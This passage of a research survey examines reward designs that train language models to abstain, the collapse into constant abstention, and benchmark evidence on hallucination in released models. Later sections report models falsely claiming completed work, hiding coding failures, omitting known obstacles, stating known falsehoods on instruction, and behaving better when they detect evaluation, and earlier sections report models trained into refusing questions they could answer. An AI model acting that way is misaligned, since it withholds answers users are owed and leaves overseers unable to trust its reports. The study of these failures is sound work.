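| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

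The three-valued reward had the highest net score in all four rows, and most of the gain came from attempting fewer questions. Without documents, both models gave fewer correct answers than they had with a prompt alone. With documents, Llama's wrong answers fell by 35 points, while its correct answers rose by about 7 points and its abstentions by 29.

The binary reward raised accuracy most. It added 14.5 points to Llama's accuracy with documents but 4.6 without them, so the model seems to have improved more at using documents than at recalling facts. Compared with the binary reward, the three-valued reward prevented 3.4 to 7.5 wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

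The pattern held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B got about 51% of the questions right both before and after training, while its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. GPT-5 got more questions right than the trained Llama model (65%) but also more wrong (28.3%). The training also did little harm outside factual questions. On grade-school math, Llama 3.1 8B went from 83.0% to 84.6% correct, whereas the model trained on "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the problems.

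Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. An attempt with probability *q* of being right earns 2*q* − 1 on average, so with an abstention reward of *a*, abstaining earns more than attempting when *q* is below (1 + *a*)/2. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. The zero reward gave the best net score, as one would expect.

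### Collapse into constant abstention

A model that often fails its training questions can learn to abstain every time. Many of its groups contain only errors and abstentions, and each of these groups makes abstention more probable. The model then attempts fewer answers and produces fewer correct ones, so still more groups lack a correct answer. If it comes to abstain every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, and the reward can no longer change its behavior.

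This happened in one of TruthRL's experiments. When a simple rule, instead of a language model, graded the answers during training, Llama ended up abstaining on about 96% of questions and getting essentially none right. A rule that misses correct answers in unexpected wording would have this effect, because it makes groups appear to contain no correct answer.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) called the problem an "abstention trap". They applied TruthRL's reward to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention.

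Their repair has two parts, the first of which is a reward that depends on whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the worked group with a correct answer, this lowers the abstention's advantage from 0.30 to −0.58. In the group without one, the abstention's advantage stays at 1.73 and the errors' at −0.58, so this reward alone does not remove the pressure that causes the collapse.

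The other part is a first training stage in which half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group without a correct answer has no effect on training. The model can improve its answers before the second stage, which uses the group-dependent reward on every question. The table gives correct and wrong answers, with the net score in parentheses for the last two methods. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, which were not in the training data.

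| Model and test | Prompt only | Binary reward | TruthRL's reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 (23) | 42.7 / 16.7 (26) |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 (35) | 57.7 / 9.5 (48) |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 (7) | 26.3 / 24.2 (2) |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 25.2 / 7.0 (18) | 43.0 / 21.8 (21) |

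KARL recovered many of the correct answers lost under TruthRL's reward, but it also made more errors. For Llama the tradeoff was worthwhile, especially on BioASQ. For Qwen on Natural Questions, KARL gave 14 more correct answers per hundred questions and 19 more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues report KARL as the best method there too, because their reliability score penalizes frequent abstention more heavily than the net score does.

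Tests of the separate parts confirm that the first stage matters most. With the group-dependent reward alone, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong on Natural Questions, close to the result with TruthRL's reward. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

### Why the drift penalty does not prevent collapse

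One might expect the drift penalty to pull a collapsing model back, since the original model answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved in August 2026 that it can fail to do so. Let *p* be the probability that the model attempts a question, *v* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) the log-odds of attempting it, and *v*₀ the original model's log-odds. If an attempt earns *m* points on average and β is the strength of the drift penalty, the two forces on *v* are

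- from the reward: *p*(1 − *p*) × *m*
- from the drift penalty: −*p*(1 − *p*) × β(*v* − *v*₀)

The forces from the reward and the drift penalty both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so they shrink toward zero together as the model stops answering. The factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions, about 0.01 when it attempts 1%, and 0.0001 when it attempts one in ten thousand. A model that hardly ever answers gives the reward almost no attempts to act on. The drift penalty is an average over the model's own responses, so the missing answers barely affect it.

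In the setting that Che and colleagues analyze, collapse requires three conditions. Answering every training question must earn a negative reward on average. Training must be able to change the probability of abstaining. The questions must also share the parameters that decide whether to answer, so that learning to abstain on hard questions makes the model abstain on easy ones too. Under these conditions the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so a developer watching only the average reward would see steady improvement.

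Their experiments reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose first word determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 questions that it could reliably answer, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so the training had made it refuse without removing its knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

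Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In a group with three abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When attempts are this rare, the model trains as if the penalty were 1 and the confidence threshold 50%, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 90%.

TruthRL's success is consistent with this. Its penalty is already 1, so there is nothing to cancel, and its training questions may not have met the condition that answering every question loses points. Before training, Llama's net score was 5 on CRAG with documents and −17 on Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse. The proof does not cover an ordinary language model that words its refusals freely. Che and colleagues also chose their training questions to satisfy the condition.

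*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models on multiple-choice medical questions, varying the reward for abstaining. When the models had to answer, IBM's Granite 2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.5% correctly.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
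| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped once the threshold exceeded its accuracy, as the theory predicts, while Qwen's accuracy stayed above every threshold and it never collapsed into abstention. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the same reward clearly affected the two models very differently. On open-ended math, however, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and by the end of training the model didn't abstain at all.

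### Rewards that follow the chance of success

One fixed reward may not suit every question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated a question's difficulty from the group's success rate *s*, the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. It then added 1 − 2*s* to the abstention's advantage. In the worked group with one correct answer and two errors, *s* is one-third and the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If every attempt succeeds, the adjustment is −1.

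They made the adjustment after computing the advantages because changing the reward alters the group average. In the same example group, raising the abstention's reward to one-third would lower the correct answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35. When Pan and colleagues tried changing the reward instead, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

The adjustment leaves the threshold at 50% and strengthens the incentives on either side of it. In a group with no correct answer, it raises the abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73, which would make a collapse more likely. Its benefits were small. On *AbstentionBench*, the collection of unanswerable questions from Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did better with the adjustment than with TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was almost the same. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small could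 be due to chance.

Search agents, which look for documents over several steps before answering, have an additional incentive to abstain too much because refusing is easier than searching. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *To Answer or to Abstain*, using Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. When they trained the model without first showing it examples of searching, an abstention reward of only 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of the questions.

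They replaced the fixed reward with one based on the model's estimated chance of answering each question correctly, *s*, which they measured before this training:

abstention reward = 1 − *s*^γ

The exponent γ, called "courage", lies between 0 and 1. Abstaining on a question with a 20% chance of success earns 0.8 points when γ is 1, but only 0.28 when γ is 0.2. With the lower value, answering earns more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above about 25%, instead of 50%. A further correction lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than these estimates imply and raises it when the model abstains less often, which counteracts a collapse before it is complete.

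The table gives results, averaged over three sets of questions, for a model that first learned to search from 5,000 examples. The figure for wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 22 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 30 |
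| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25 |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 30 |

With γ at 0.2, the model avoided nearly seven wrong answers for each correct one it lost. It also gave 4 more correct answers per hundred than the model with a fixed reward of 0.2, with about the same number of errors. This advantage disappeared at higher levels of caution. The greater benefit was stability. The adaptive reward also worked on the model that had seen no search examples, which had refused nearly everything under every positive fixed reward tested. No adaptive setting raised accuracy above that of the model with no abstention reward, so here too the gains came from attempting fewer questions.

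Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that a reward based on a model's chance of success may teach it to refuse questions about minority cultures and less widely used languages most often, because models tend to know less about these subjects.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A different approach has the model answer every question and state how confident it is, and leaves the decision to abstain until after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

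*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts. A correct answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.51 at 30%. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.09 at 30%. If the answer has probability *q* of being right, the average reward works out to

*q*² − (*c* − *q*)²

This is highest when *c* equals *q*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then *q*², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct.

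The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, would average −0.25. Damani and colleagues prove that a logarithmic penalty has a similar flaw even with the correctness term. An honest 50% answer then averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, still below the 0 for a deliberate error.

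They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose answers require combining several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, math and common sense. The calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Training | Correct | Calibration error | Correct, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
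|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Accuracy on the training task rose by about the same amount with either reward, so that gain comes from the correctness term. RLCR's contribution is the confidence figure, which lets a user or a program discard low-confidence answers, although the model still answers about 38% of the questions wrongly. On unfamiliar datasets the confidence remained too high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

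Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from abstention and arrived at the same reward. They first stated a threshold *t* in each prompt, as in an open rubric, and varied it at random during training. The model abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold, and too often even when *t* was zero and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

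They then considered a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. If an answer has probability *q* of being correct, attempting it earns 2*q* − 1 on average. This is more than the reward for abstaining exactly when *q* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the threshold for answering.

Instead of telling the model the threshold, they had it state its confidence *c*, with the rule that its answer counts whenever *c* is at least *t*. They averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

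- Correct answer: *c* + ∫ (2*t* − 1) d*t* from *c* to 1 = 2*c* − *c*²
- Wrong answer: −*c* + ∫ (2*t* − 1) d*t* from *c* to 1 = −*c*²

RLCR gives exactly these rewards. Training for accurate confidence therefore prepares a model for every threshold, so a medical service and a trivia game could use the same model with different cutoffs.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on math problems, then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its accuracy was 6.2% before training and 5.8% after, so it had learned no new facts. But the chance that it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%, compared with 84% for GPT-5. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, the trained model would still answer between 40% and 46% of the questions wrongly, down from between 80% and 86%. Training on math therefore improved the model's confidence estimates on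 factual questions, but not enough to make such a small model reliable.

Che and colleagues recommend this approach as the remedy for collapse, because a model that always states a confidence keeps receiving a training signal. They also recommend giving the correctness term more than its usual weight. A model that states its true chance of being correct, *q*, receives an average reward of *q*². This is almost flat near zero, so raising that chance on a very hard question from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 points.

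Two papers from October 2026 extend these methods. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in both its reasoning and its answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to the idea that failed for Wu and colleagues and trains a model to adapt its abstentions to a target in the prompt without an outside rule.

Almost all of these experiments used questions with one short answer that a grader could mark right or wrong, and most of the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with three outcomes suits long answers poorly. Wu and colleagues moved toward longer answers by having the model attach a confidence to each step of a math solution and treating the lowest as its confidence in the final answer. After training, a correct step got a higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the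 time, up from 62%. The method relies on the final answer alone, so it doesn't carry over directly to text without one, such as a biography.

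## Whether released models fabricate less, 2025 to 2026

Most experiments with abstention rewards used models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Evidence about released models comes mainly from independent benchmarks and developers' tests of their own products. The AA-Omniscience benchmark is especially useful because Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers and abstentions separately and has tested new models with it since November 2025.

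### How AA-Omniscience tests recall

Jackson and colleagues chose 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the faulty ones. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce because the wording was too ambiguous to repair. Every remaining question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.

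The models take the test without a search engine, documents or other tools, so browsing cannot explain any improvement in their scores. This makes the test harder than ordinary use of a chatbot that searches the web. But Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs its own knowledge even to search well. For example, it should recognize that a question about "MCP" probably concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and not search for "Multi Client Persistence".

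Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other models did. The table gives some of the November 2025 results. The wrong-answer shares, and the net scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
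|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Of the 36 models tested, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more correct answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 made about ten more errors per hundred questions because it guessed more often. Haiku made the fewest errors of the four models in the table, but it answered far fewer questions correctly than the others. Although the models were told that abstaining was better than answering wrongly, all but one of the 36 attempted at least 65% of the questions.

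These scores are low partly because the agent tried the questions on leading models and used the results to keep the test difficult. The models of 2025 therefore faced questions selected for being hard for their generation. A wrong-answer share of 31% on this test does not mean that 31% of a chatbot's everyday answers were wrong.

### The October 2026 revision

By October 2026 some questions had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Artificial Analysis removed them and released version 1.1, on which most models score lower than before. The best scores of 2025 and December 2026 therefore come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them does not measure progress exactly.

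Comparing scores across the two versions probably understates the improvement, however. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. If 20 of the questions it got right are removed, its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, its wrong-answer share rises from 10% to 12.5%, and its net score drops from 70 to 62.5. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because the formula ignores questions that the model answers correctly. That makes the hallucination rate the easiest measure to compare across versions, although an older model may have got some of the removed questions wrong.

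Training on the benchmark's questions could also raise scores. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. When it tested 86 models for the launch of version 1.1, their net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If developers had trained on the published questions, the public scores should have been noticeably higher.

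### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It answers about 12% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, but could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published scores are rounded. Reasoning for longer makes little difference. At two lower reasoning settings, Fable gets 77% or 78% right and about 13% wrong.

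Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus, Fable makes far fewer errors but is no more inclined to abstain when it lacks an answer. The wrong-answer share is the share of questions a model does not get right, multiplied by its hallucination rate:

- Claude 4.1 Opus: 64% × 48% = 31%
- Claude Fable 5.2: 21% × 57% = 12%

Fable would get about 10% of questions wrong if it had the hallucination rate of Opus, the older model, while Opus would get about 36% wrong if it had Fable's hallucination rate and its own accuracy. The whole reduction in wrong answers therefore comes from Fable answering more questions correctly. Fable's higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean it is more prone to guess, since the two models failed on different questions.

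Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have hallucination rates of about 4%, the lowest on the benchmark. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was roughly 80%, more than three times Haiku's. When Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA in early 2026, it got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, so it abstained on only about 1%. The researchers had not told the model that abstaining was better than guessing, which explains some of the contrast with Gemini 4.

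The Gemini 4 models have a hallucination rate of 4%, so they can answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini's accuracy can therefore be at most about 66%, because a higher accuracy at the same hallucination rate would put its net score above 64. The two Gemini models must get at least 13 fewer questions right per hundred than Fable does at its best setting, and they leave at least a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

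The table shows what three possible accuracies would imply. The last column assumes a correct answer earns one point and gives the penalty for a wrong answer at which the Gemini model would begin to outscore Fable.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Net score | Penalty at which it overtakes Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | |
| Gemini 4, if 65% right | 65% | 1.4% | 64 | 1.3 |
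| Gemini 4, if 50% right | 50% | 2.0% | 48 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 4, if 35% right | 35% | 2.6% | 32 | 4.7 |

In these cases Fable makes roughly five to nine times as many errors as Gemini. Fable is the better choice for a trivia game, where a wrong guess does little harm. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Fable would score −29 and a Gemini model with only 35% accuracy would score about 12. A hospital that wanted a model to answer from memory would therefore do better with the Gemini model, despite its lower accuracy.

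The benchmark cannot distinguish Gemini's justified abstentions from excessive ones. To estimate how many correct answers Gemini withholds, a tester would have to make it guess on every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. The scores also don't show how Google changed the models' behavior, because training on labeled refusals, rewarding abstention, or applying a confidence cutoff after training could each produce a low hallucination rate.

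### OpenAI's tests after GPT-5

Developers' own tests cover a wider range of tasks than AA-Omniscience, but they do not show steady progress either. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that after the update, correct answers on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, which lowered the net score from −3 to −8. The changes are small, but they show that training a model for one purpose can coincide with worse behavior elsewhere.

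OpenAI later compared three of its reasoning models on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, with a language model that could search the web as the grader. The news site Aigazine took these figures from the system card for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Claim error rate | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

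GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures before GPT-5.2 did better. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, on ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of answers. GPT-5's reported claim error rate has since fallen by three-quarters, while its share of answers with a major error has risen by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or its way of counting claims. The two claim error rates for GPT-5 differ by more than the rates for the three models in the table do, so comparisons between models are reliable only within a single test.

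In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

A relative reduction leaves out how often the model is wrong. A fall from 20% of claims being wrong to 9.5% is a 52.5% reduction, and so is a fall from 2% to 0.95%. "Fewer hallucinated claims" can also mean fewer per answer, which a model could achieve by writing shorter answers.

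### Conversations flagged by users

OpenAI again used flagged conversations to test GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, removed identifying details, and had the new model answer. It then measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. Both measures are useful because a model can avoid the flagged error but make a new one.

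Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat errors that had been flagged. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons very little, so they do not depend on giving it more time to check itself.

This test has an advantage over trivia questions because the errors arose in real use. OpenAI warns that error rates on it are much higher than in ordinary conversations, since it consists of cases in which a model had already failed. Selecting cases this way also complicates comparisons between models. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, but mostly in different conversations. If a developer collects 100 conversations in which the first model failed, that model might fail again in 60 of them and the second in about 10. The second model would seem to make one-sixth as many errors, although the two are equally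 reliable in everyday use.

How much this effect helped Astra depends on which models made the flagged errors. The test was biased against GPT-5.6 Sol if many of the errors were Sol's, but the comparison is fairer if most came from older models. OpenAI also used flagged conversations to train GPT-4's reward model. If it did something similar with later models, they could do better on this kind of test than on others. OpenAI repeated the test in October 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller release, according to the contents of its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

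*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), contrasts the strong benchmark results of GPT-6.2, the next major release, with developers' reports of unstable behavior, poor communication and more hallucination. Launch-day impressions are weak evidence about an error rate, because people post about surprising failures more readily than about correct answers. But OpenAI's tests also found that GPT-6.2 had become worse at reporting problems in its work.

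### More answers and more errors from Claude

Anthropic's results vary in a similar way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes reducing hallucination as a core aim of that model's training. The model did better than any earlier Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty, including resistance to false premises. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic reported that hallucination was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

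Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. OpenAI's o3 had changed in the same way relative to o1, though its net score fell further.

Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when a developer told it to and it judged the harm to be low. Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain would not prevent these false statements, because the model isn't uncertain. The user is still misinformed, and can't tell whether the model made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction.

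### False reports of completed work

Models increasingly write software and carry out other long tasks, then report what they have done. A claim that all tests passed is a fabrication if the model never ran them. It may do more damage than a wrong date, because a person who believes it has little reason to inspect the work.

To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports. It counted false statements in their final messages about completed actions, access to tools, checks performed, or work continuing in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports four times as often as Astra. As in its test with a disabled search tool, OpenAI left out the instructions against deception that its products include.

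Anthropic measured a similar behavior. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis of the models' system card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line and Fable belongs to its most capable class, so a comparison with the preceding Opus model would better show how much Anthropic's best models had improved.

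Even after these gains, Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data. The company also set out how it would report such incidents in future. The cases show that the problem persists outside purpose-built tests, but six incidents selected by the developer are not enough to estimate how common it is.

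GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, 2026, reversed some of the progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that they behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of the relevant tests "Blocker Deception". Omitting an obstacle is not always fabrication. If a model cannot open one of five files and summarizes the other four without mentioning the fifth, it misleads the user, even though every sentence of the summary may be true. If it says that it reviewed all five, it has fabricated a completed action.

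*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a finding by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't name the model it was compared with. If that model is GPT-6 Astra and the test resembles September's, in which GPT-6 Astra's rate was a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's, then GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would be half of Sol's. GPT-6.2 Astra would still be more honest than Sol, which OpenAI was selling in the summer, but the advantage over Sol would have shrunk from fourfold to twofold in under three months.

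Honesty tests can also understate how often a model makes false reports, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, and therefore regards even an unchanged score as a decline.

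### Invented citations in court

Court filings like the Crown Prosecution Service's are the clearest public record of fabrication, because a judge or opposing lawyer can confirm that a cited case does not exist. But the number of such filings does not measure how often models fabricate.

The number of known court filings with invented citations depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often the models invent a case, how often lawyers fail to check, and how often someone notices. Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year, and 200 of them (0.2%) reach the court with an invented citation. If better models then halve that rate while the number of AI-assisted filings grows to 400,000, the courts receive 400 such filings, twice as many as before. If judges also checked citations more carefully, the number of known cases would rise further.

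A falling count would also be ambiguous, because lawyers may have become more careful. Measuring the models themselves requires giving each one the same legal tasks and checking every citation. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark close to this with the legal AI company Harvey, using 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work, and in the latest version they also check it against the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This scoring is closer than a claim error rate to how a court views a fictitious precedent, since one invented case can discredit an otherwise accurate brief.

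### The reliability of developers' figures

Several of the encouraging results come from the companies that sell the models, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 showed how unstable such figures can be. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement:

| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
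|---|---|---|---|
| Early afternoon, September 3 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
| Early evening, September 3 | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

The table gives what OpenAI called the hallucination rate. Astra's published advantage over its predecessor rose to nearly fivefold for a short time, then returned to less than threefold. Astra did better in both versions of the figures, so the change casts more doubt on the size of the improvement than on its existence.

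OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It described the changes as corrections meant to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark work at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, because companies are often still settling these details in the days before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a result. The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy were more suspicious, and pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions until it gets a better score.

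Variation of a few points matters little when a model scores 80%, but it is as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. The number of test items matters for the same reason, but it was not disclosed, which Reuel and Hardy also criticized. If 4.2% is a share of independent test answers, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 3.9 points with 100 items, 1.8 points with 500 and 0.6 points with 5,000. Chance could easily turn 4.2% into 2% with 100 items but almost certainly not with 5,000, in which case a reader would look for a change in the method.

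Users may also get worse results than the published figures suggest. OpenAI noted in its announcement that each score was the highest at any level of reasoning effort, whereas most people use whatever setting the product selects. In the system card, OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. On September 22 it revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

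Independent testers make mistakes as well. The announcement of AA-Omniscience gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. But Jackson and colleagues published their formulas, their instructions to the models and a tenth of their questions, so outsiders can check much of the work. They also ran some models ten times, and the net scores hardly varied. Grading is simpler than in OpenAI's automated fact checking, since the grader only has to compare a name or number with a reference.

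### Separating the causes

To find out what made a model fabricate less, a developer would run an ablation, which means training several copies of the model and removing or changing one ingredient in each. One copy might have no reward for abstaining, another no factual checks during training, and a third a smaller base model. Academic teams have run ablations on small models, but no developer has published one that separates the effects of human feedback, browsing, scale and training to abstain in a leading commercial model.

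OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Astra was also more capable than its predecessor. Any of these differences could have reduced false reports of completed work, and OpenAI has not published their separate effects.

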